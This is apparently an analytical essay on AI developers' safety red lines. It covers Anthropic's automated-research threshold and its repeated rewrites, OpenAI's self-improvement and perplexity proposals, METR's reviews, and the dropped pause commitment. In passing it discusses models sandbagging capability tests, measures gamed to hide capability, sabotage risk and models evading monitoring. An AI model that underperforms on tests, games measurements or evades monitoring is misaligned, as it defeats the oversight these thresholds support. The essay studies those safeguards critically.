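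"Has crossed" and "cannot rule out" rules put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task ten times out of ten. Nobody has shown that it can do the task, so under a "has crossed" rule the developer carries on as before. But a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the tests haven't ruled out a fairly capable model. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, that lack of evidence is a reason to add safeguards. Making a 1% success rate equally implausible would take almost 290 failures in a row.

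In bets on AI, doubt usually counts against the person claiming that a milestone has been reached. Scott Alexander, for example, had to wait for his $100 while there was doubt about a llama's bell in an AI-generated image. That is fair between two bettors, but a developer that waits for certainty before treating a red line on weapons as crossed may not have it until an attack has happened.

The precaution is worth taking when *p*, the probability that the model is over the line, is greater than *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of the safeguards and *H* is the expected loss they would prevent if the model is over the line. If the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, any probability above 1% justifies them. A large company can afford filters and better security, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to act while unsure whether its model was over the line.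 Stopping development would cost far more, so a company would have a stronger motive to demand proof first. The ASL-3 case is therefore weak evidence about how developers would treat red lines that require more expensive responses.

Adopting safeguards because a model might have crossed a red line doesn't settle whether it has. Almost a year after activating its safeguards, Anthropic was still applying them and still couldn't say with confidence whether its models had crossed the line. This matters little for safety, but it means nobody can date the crossing or use it to score a forecast.

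On 14 May 2025, days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed its security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, employees working for a capable foreign government. The amended version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A skilled employee who steals the weights for personal gain would fall outside the new standard, but the old one did not explicitly exclude such a person. Anthropic calls the revision minor and published a marked-up copy. The capability threshold did not change, but the security requirement it triggers became easier to meet. How much the edit mattered depends on whether the safeguards Anthropic activated would also have met the earlier wording, which can't be determined from the two texts.

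### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves AI. A model can reach it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It can also reach it by speeding up progress so much that, for several months, a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

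The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the red line comes too late. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the normal speed would amount to two and a half years' worth, which the post rounds up to three. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI could make six jumps as large as the one from o1 to o3 before it had to stop. If "several" means three, the total is 15 months of progress. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with OpenAI's fivefold increase.

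The post also argues that nobody can measure the speed-up, because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. This seems right, since two honest people could easily disagree about whether a later pair of models was as far apart as o1 and o3. The post also suggests that measurement error might already hide a fivefold speed-up, citing an Epoch AI estimate of progress in pretraining efficiency with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change should still be visible on that measure, though researchers measure progress in later stages of training less precisely.

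Its complaint about outside evaluation is easier to check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 names external testers for biological risk, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), but none for self-improvement. Outside evaluation looks feasible, since METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate the company's speed-up in November, though with a wide range.

The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined the safeguards that would end a halt. Read strictly, the promise is stronger without a definition, because the halt would continue indefinitely. But OpenAI writes the definition itself, and could end the halt by publishing an undemanding one. The framework also has an escape clause. If a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor,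 and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

As a replacement, the post proposes that developers halt when METR finds that an AI can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a human expert two months. This is much better, but it still needs to specify whether the two months are working time or calendar time. Two months of working time is about 330 hours, whereas two calendar months is about 1,460 hours. With the post's assumed doubling time of 3.5 months, AI would reach the second figure about seven months after the first.

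Later, in November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining results, which are relevant to the complaint about measurement. It proposed them as a basis for limits that all developers would share.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were split on whether to set red lines for the automation of AI research, although 20 of them named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even those who supported red lines saw problems with them. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 researchers and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

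Field and colleagues group the problems under three headings, one of which is specification. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but a benchmark score may have little to do with the danger. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. The critics' alternative to OpenAI's threshold illustrates the trade-off, since a model could be excellent at long software tasks but poor at choosing which experiments to run.

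Enforcement is another problem. A researcher at a leading company thought getting people to verify that they were following the rules would be a nightmare, and some participants feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, because a line that comes too early blocks useful work and one that comes too late doesn't help. One participant expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

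Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. But the two complement each other. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has reached a red line unless it reports something, and a red line is meant to oblige the company to stop, which a report doesn't do.

Only one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections and recommendations, so we can't infer from the split what the field as a whole believes. An AI model also sorted the participants into camps. The interviews were about red lines for automated research, and the same people might be happier with a line for biological weapons, where the harm is more concrete. The three difficulties are more useful than the number of people in each camp, because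 each is an argument that readers can assess without knowing how many people hold it.

### An attempt at shared thresholds

Anterola and colleagues try to solve the specification problem by translating the companies' wording into common minimum thresholds. For deliberate misuse they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. This depends on who can use the model as well as on what it can do, so the same model may be acceptable inside a company and unacceptable on the open internet.

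For cybercrime, they start from an outside estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to the most capable models of spring 2026 might add about $68 billion. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They describe these figures as illustrative, since many of the inputs are their own guesses. The $1 billion benchmark is also a poor match, because it comes from California's definition of a single catastrophic incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes.

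Their proposed threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. A model reaches the threshold if it can complete the whole attack at least once within a fixed computing budget. The rule has to specify the budget because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. The first models to complete the attack were both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in the more recent of two evaluations.

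OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold. An earlier version had mentioned the danger but put off setting a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite left the category out. A threshold shared by both companies would have covered both models. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its written thresholds didn't require any.

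The rule proposed by Anterola and colleagues has a statistical flaw. It counts the threshold as reached only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. They avoid a minimum such as 5% because somebody would have to defend the number. With ten attempts each, requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would have counted Mythos Preview as reaching the threshold, but not GPT-5.5.

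For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, the overall chance only doubles, and it stays tiny if a later stage nearly always fails. Existing tests mostly measure planning and knowledge of the literature. There is no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with the later stages, which have the most serious potential consequences. All three companies' biological thresholds therefore rely on tests of the parts that are easiest to measure.

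### A limit based on perplexity

The newest proposal uses a measure that developers already calculate. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is its average surprisal, the same quantity that can score a forecaster. If the model gave probability *q*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *n* tokens

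loss = (1/*n*) Σ log₂(1/*q*ᵢ)

perplexity = 2^loss

A loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that perplexity could inform shared safety standards. He included the company's own figures, although they show competitors where it stands. He suggested that developers share limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes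 relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So the proposal has a source of evidence but no pass mark or adjudicator. The pass mark may be harder to supply, because nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities will appear at which perplexity.

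Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return, called loss an excellent research tool, and gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own published graph also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure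 of Intelligence*. A limit set just past GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. A cap would then at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses and asked for "other measurements" as well, so the two companies are closer on this point than the exchange suggests.

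The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies could game the measure. A developer could easily escape the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its surprisal at the first Z is infinite, which makes its perplexity infinite too. It could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might find it unclear whether a new way of splitting text into tokens was an evasion or an improvement.

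This is a good objection to relying on perplexity alone, but it also applies to capability tests. A company can make a model look weak on these tests by not trying very hard to get its best performance, and Anthropic's 2024 review shows that this can happen without intent to deceive.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If that is right, a perplexity limit could slow capability gains but make each one riskier.

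Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the slowdown without using them, so a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party does the judging, because they think a flawed standard is better than none and companies could correct it over time.

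Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than perplexity is, but harder to measure consistently across companies. Anthropic has adopted a limit that doesn't require measuring capability. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anyone with access to the company's records could check the number of days, once the company had defined what counts as a new frontier model.

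## What happened when Anthropic approached its threshold for automated research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented test so far of an AI red line set in advance. Anthropic published and dated each version of the threshold, an outside evaluator examined the company's internal data, and in November 2026 the company declared that it had met the threshold. By then it had changed both the threshold's wording and the response required for crossing it.

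The threshold concerns AI that carries out AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic has a separate threshold for this ability because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers in its policy very quickly.

### The first wordings

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could replicate and adapt without human help. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities described in the original threshold didn't justify those safeguards. In the same update, it added a threshold for AI that can "significantly advance AI development".

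The October 2024 update also dropped the tests Anthropic had specified beforehand. Instead, the company had to make the case that each model was far enough below every threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger an alarm too early. That is reasonable, but it meant the company would decide case by case what evidence was good enough.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. The lower level required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with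 the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. The higher level required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights.

This change mostly made the threshold clearer, because people can more easily agree on whether a model could do a junior colleague's job than on whether it "significantly" advances AI development.

Version 2.1 also had a "cannot rule out" rule, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic. But Anthropic could assume a model was below both research thresholds if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

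### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's automated tests, scoring so high that they could no longer separate a model below the threshold from one above it. The high scores didn't show that the model had crossed the threshold, because a junior researcher also has to manage vague projects that last for weeks.

Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of 16 of its staff. Five first said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to. Anthropic asked only those five again, and the final count was zero out of 16. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4.

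The company presented the second round as a way to clarify what the five had meant. It also admitted that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

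Critics accused Anthropic of one-sided scrutiny, and they had a point. Whatever the true number, rechecking only the people who gave the inconvenient answer could lower the count but not raise it. Suppose a fifth of the people on each side had misread the question. Rechecking everyone would move one person from yes to no and about two from no to yes, so the count would rise from five to six. Rechecking only the five who said yes would lower it to four.

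It is also odd that all five changed their answers. If the question was so confusing that everyone who said yes had misunderstood it, the other 11 answers are suspect too. If the five understood it but gave way when their employer asked again, their second answers are less reliable than their first. They may instead have thought harder about what a junior researcher does, but then the other 11 should have had the same chance to reconsider.

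The burden of proof Anthropic had set itself was still in force, so doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold should have counted as a crossing. It is hard to see how this survey and the company's own remarks about subjectivity showed that the model was far enough below the threshold.

However, declaring that the model had crossed the threshold would have changed little in practice, because Anthropic had in effect already carried out most of the response. It had activated its ASL-3 safeguards nine months earlier, and the sabotage report covered much of what the required written case was meant to cover.

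Anthropic's first Risk Report, published later that month, also used a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from staff. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

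### Three rewrites in five months

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the threshold it had found hard to rule out, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the threshold for automated research covers only AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

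Anthropic no longer had a threshold for when a model could do a junior researcher's job. A new threshold partly replaced it, covering AI systems with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. These are models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly do lasting damage. But for models at that level, Anthropic itself committed to describing the situation in its Risk Reports.

Version 3.0 defined the higher level more clearly than the short description in version 2.1. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed once it determined that a model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The dates fixed the baseline, as OpenAI had fixed its baseline for biological risk at the tools available in 2021.

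The word "determine" made the threshold harder to cross, though. In 2025, if Anthropic had been evenly divided over whether its model was above the threshold, it would have had to act as though it was. From February 2026, it could carry on in that situation because it would not have determined that the model was above the threshold.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified the threshold for automated research. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years" into one could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress, which is much harder to double. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", which it has to estimate because nobody can observe it.

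Version 3.1 added a second way to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models would meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This addition probably made little difference, because a company with such models would almost certainly more than double its progress.

Anthropic described the April change in two slightly different ways. It wrote on its web page that neither of that month's two updates significantly changed the policy's substance, but acknowledged in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes", intended to better reflect its underlying intent.

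Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, made the threshold harder to cross. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could" do so.

Anthropic explained that it didn't want to count cases where overall progress was steady or slowing and AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Such a trend might well continue without speeding up, and the threshold was meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, and past rates of progress are easier to check than hypothetical ones. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

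| Date | Wording | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" (as summarised in the changelog) | New line |
| March 2025 | Lower level: automate an entry-level researcher. Higher level: "dramatic acceleration" | Clearer |
| February 2026 | "compress two years" of progress into one; no lower level | Lower level gone; higher level clearer, but crossed only if Anthropic "determines" it |
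| April 2026 | Double the rate of progress expected without AI, or replace all research staff | Clearer, and harder than the looser reading of February's text |
| July 2026 | Double the expected rate and also the fastest past rate | Harder, though partly easier to check |

### What "double" means

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one, and since growth multiplies, that is 9 × 9 = 81 times. In general, if progress runs at *a* times the normal rate,

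growth in one year = 9ᵃ

Growth of 18 times is double the normal 9, but it corresponds to a rate of only about 1.3 times normal. A reader who mistook it for a doubled rate would conclude much too early that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The example also shows how demanding the test is. If computing power keeps tripling each year, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, or three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

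In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out what this implies for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters about as much as their labour, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic one, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates that labour would have to be sped up ten times by now.

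The same model shows why the April clarification mattered. If researchers were only twice as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). In Anthropic's example, effective scale would then grow about 14-fold a year, far short of 81-fold.

Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. These reports are weak support, because METR had found in May that such surveys are hard to trust.

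### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It covered models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

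In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

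METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that means 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, growth in a year instead of 81-fold. At that rate, a company would reach 81-fold growth less than six days after the end of the year. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

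The public sentence therefore reported the central estimate accurately but was misleading about how far Anthropic was from the threshold. A reader could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 times. Under the 2025 burden of proof, the private sentence alone would have required Anthropic to act as though it had crossed the threshold.

The July rewrite may not have determined the August verdict. The April test compared the speed of Anthropic's research with how fast it would go without AI, and the estimated speedup on that test was just below twofold. The company would have been close to the threshold under either wording.

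### METR's two reviews

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's data at the company's invitation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and looked at staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models.

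METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. Models can cross the threshold and still pose a low risk, because METR treats it as an early warning that is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

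The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the months after July. In it, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the period of comparison is March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

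The estimate is very uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The policy's formula turns these differences into enormous ones:

| Rate of progress compared with normal | Where the figure comes from | Growth in one year |
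|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest estimate for October | 11 times |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 22 times |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private August report | 76 times |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 81 times |
| 2.9 | METR's highest estimate for October | 585 times |

The gap between 76 and 81 hardly matters in a range from 11 to 585. Even after 11 weeks with the data, METR's estimate was too imprecise to support a confident claim that Anthropic was just below the line or just above it.

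Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since helping other developers move faster could make AI less safe. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's account of evidence that, by METR's own description, often had several plausible interpretations.

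### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy. Progress had roughly doubled, and AI was plausibly the main reason. She stressed that she had not seen the redacted evidence and was speaking only for herself.

Her reading is natural, but it depends on which baseline matters most. The July text requires the rate of progress to double relative to both the fastest past rate and the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If overall progress had doubled, the rate without AI would still have been about 1.2 times the old rate (2 divided by 1.7), because of factors such as more staff and computing power. Overall progress was only 1.7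 times as fast as this rate without AI, so Anthropic had not met this part of the test.

The answer changes if "the rate we'd expect" means the rate that older trends would have predicted, because progress was about twice that rate, right at the threshold. Another clause in the policy favours this reading. It requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation and not to other factors such as headcount or computing power. That condition would be unnecessary if the baseline already accounted for those factors.

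The comparison with the fastest past rate raises a similar problem. METR compared recent progress with the rate over a 19-month period. If three generations of models within or before that period had improved 10% faster than that rate, the acceleration would be a factor of about 1.8 instead of 2. METR also mostly measures performance on tasks with clear answers, whereas the threshold concerns AI's capabilities as a whole.

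Cotra may well be right, but the published evidence isn't enough to show it. The dispute is partly about measurement and partly about wording that Anthropic had revised twice that year to clarify it.

### Three securities filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes the core business plan presented to investors in the filing as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. This is the ability behind the red line, and Mowshowitz reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

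Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings three days later. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, basing this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The filings don't show what changed in those eight days. Anthropic must already have known METR's findings, because it had reviewed them to make redactions. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration statement, and that risk may have encouraged Anthropic to be explicit.

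| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 14 August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2; "plausible" that it was above |
| 2 November | Anthropic's filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, on the July models | Crossing plausible, though most researchers leaned against it; risk low |
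| 5 November | METR, on October | Progress about twice as fast, with wide uncertainty |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently already crossed |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

The policy allowed such a declaration. Since April, it had counted the threshold as met if Anthropic would "observe or expect" a doubling of progress. Including expectations is a good precaution, because a company that waits for a full year of doubled progress will respond a year late. It also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that progress had already doubled.

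The weakness is that the policy sets no time limit on "expect", so it is unclear whether a doubling expected in three years would count. In August, Anthropic's central estimate was already just below two, and the company was still building stronger models. It could arguably have made the same declaration then, unless it thought the estimate was much too high or that the acceleration would soon stop.

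The declaration therefore shows when Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, but not when progress doubled. A forecaster who had predicted that Anthropic would cross the threshold in July and another who had predicted November could both argue that they were right.

### What the declaration triggered

Anthropic did not have to stop training or releasing models. Under its March 2025 policy, reaching the higher research threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security. Version 3.4 instead recommends that the whole industry adopt a comparable level of security, which should protect against the strongest plausible attackers. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Whether this change was justified is a separate question from where the threshold was.

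Three kinds of obligation remained:

- **Outside review.** If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, at least one independent reviewer must receive an almost unredacted copy and publish an assessment.
- **Planned safeguards.** Anthropic's plans for this level include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards.
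- **Conditional delays.** Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must also do so if all its competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

Some of this was already happening. Anthropic had announced in April that it had launched the security research projects, and METR had already reviewed the August report. That review was voluntary. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review but had not. Since the declaration, an outside review of a heavily redacted report no longer depends on Anthropic inviting one or the trust demanding one.

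The conditional delays are less likely to matter. To count as in the lead, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which would be hard to find with OpenAI and Google so close. The other condition requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a good case for its own safety. If rivals are close behind and even one of them is careless, neither condition is met.

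Even the duty to seek outside review is open to interpretation. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one it concludes has crossed the threshold, but it based its declaration on models it had yet to build. It could therefore argue that none of its existing models qualifies. The opposite reading seems more faithful to the policy, since the threshold explicitly includes expected progress. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027 and should show which reading the company has adopted.

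## When is rewriting a red line a correction?

In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop building more powerful AI if its safeguards fell behind. The same update removed the threshold for AI that could replace a junior researcher. Defenders call dropping the promise an overdue correction, while critics say Anthropic broke its word. Both could be partly right, since a company can have good reasons to withdraw a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it.

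### What Anthropic had promised

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised in bold type to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay releasing them, or both, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

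By May 2025, Anthropic had spelled out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready:

1. Use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the model's weights on an isolated network.
2. If that was impossible, replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security.
3. Train nothing as capable or more capable until the security standard was in place, pausing a training run if necessary.

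These steps covered only ASL-3. Anthropic had not yet worked out the details of ASL-4, the level meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model. People often describe the commitment to pause at that level as implied, because it followed from the policy's general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic could also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would propose an amendment, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amendments did not need outside approval, but the company had to publish the new text before it took effect and log the differences.

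Version 3.0 keeps that procedure and the ASL-3 safeguards, and separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger security is now only a recommendation. In place of the general promise to pause, the company publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals. It grades itself on these goals but says they are not hard commitments. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures.

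### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defends the change with an argument that has four main premises.

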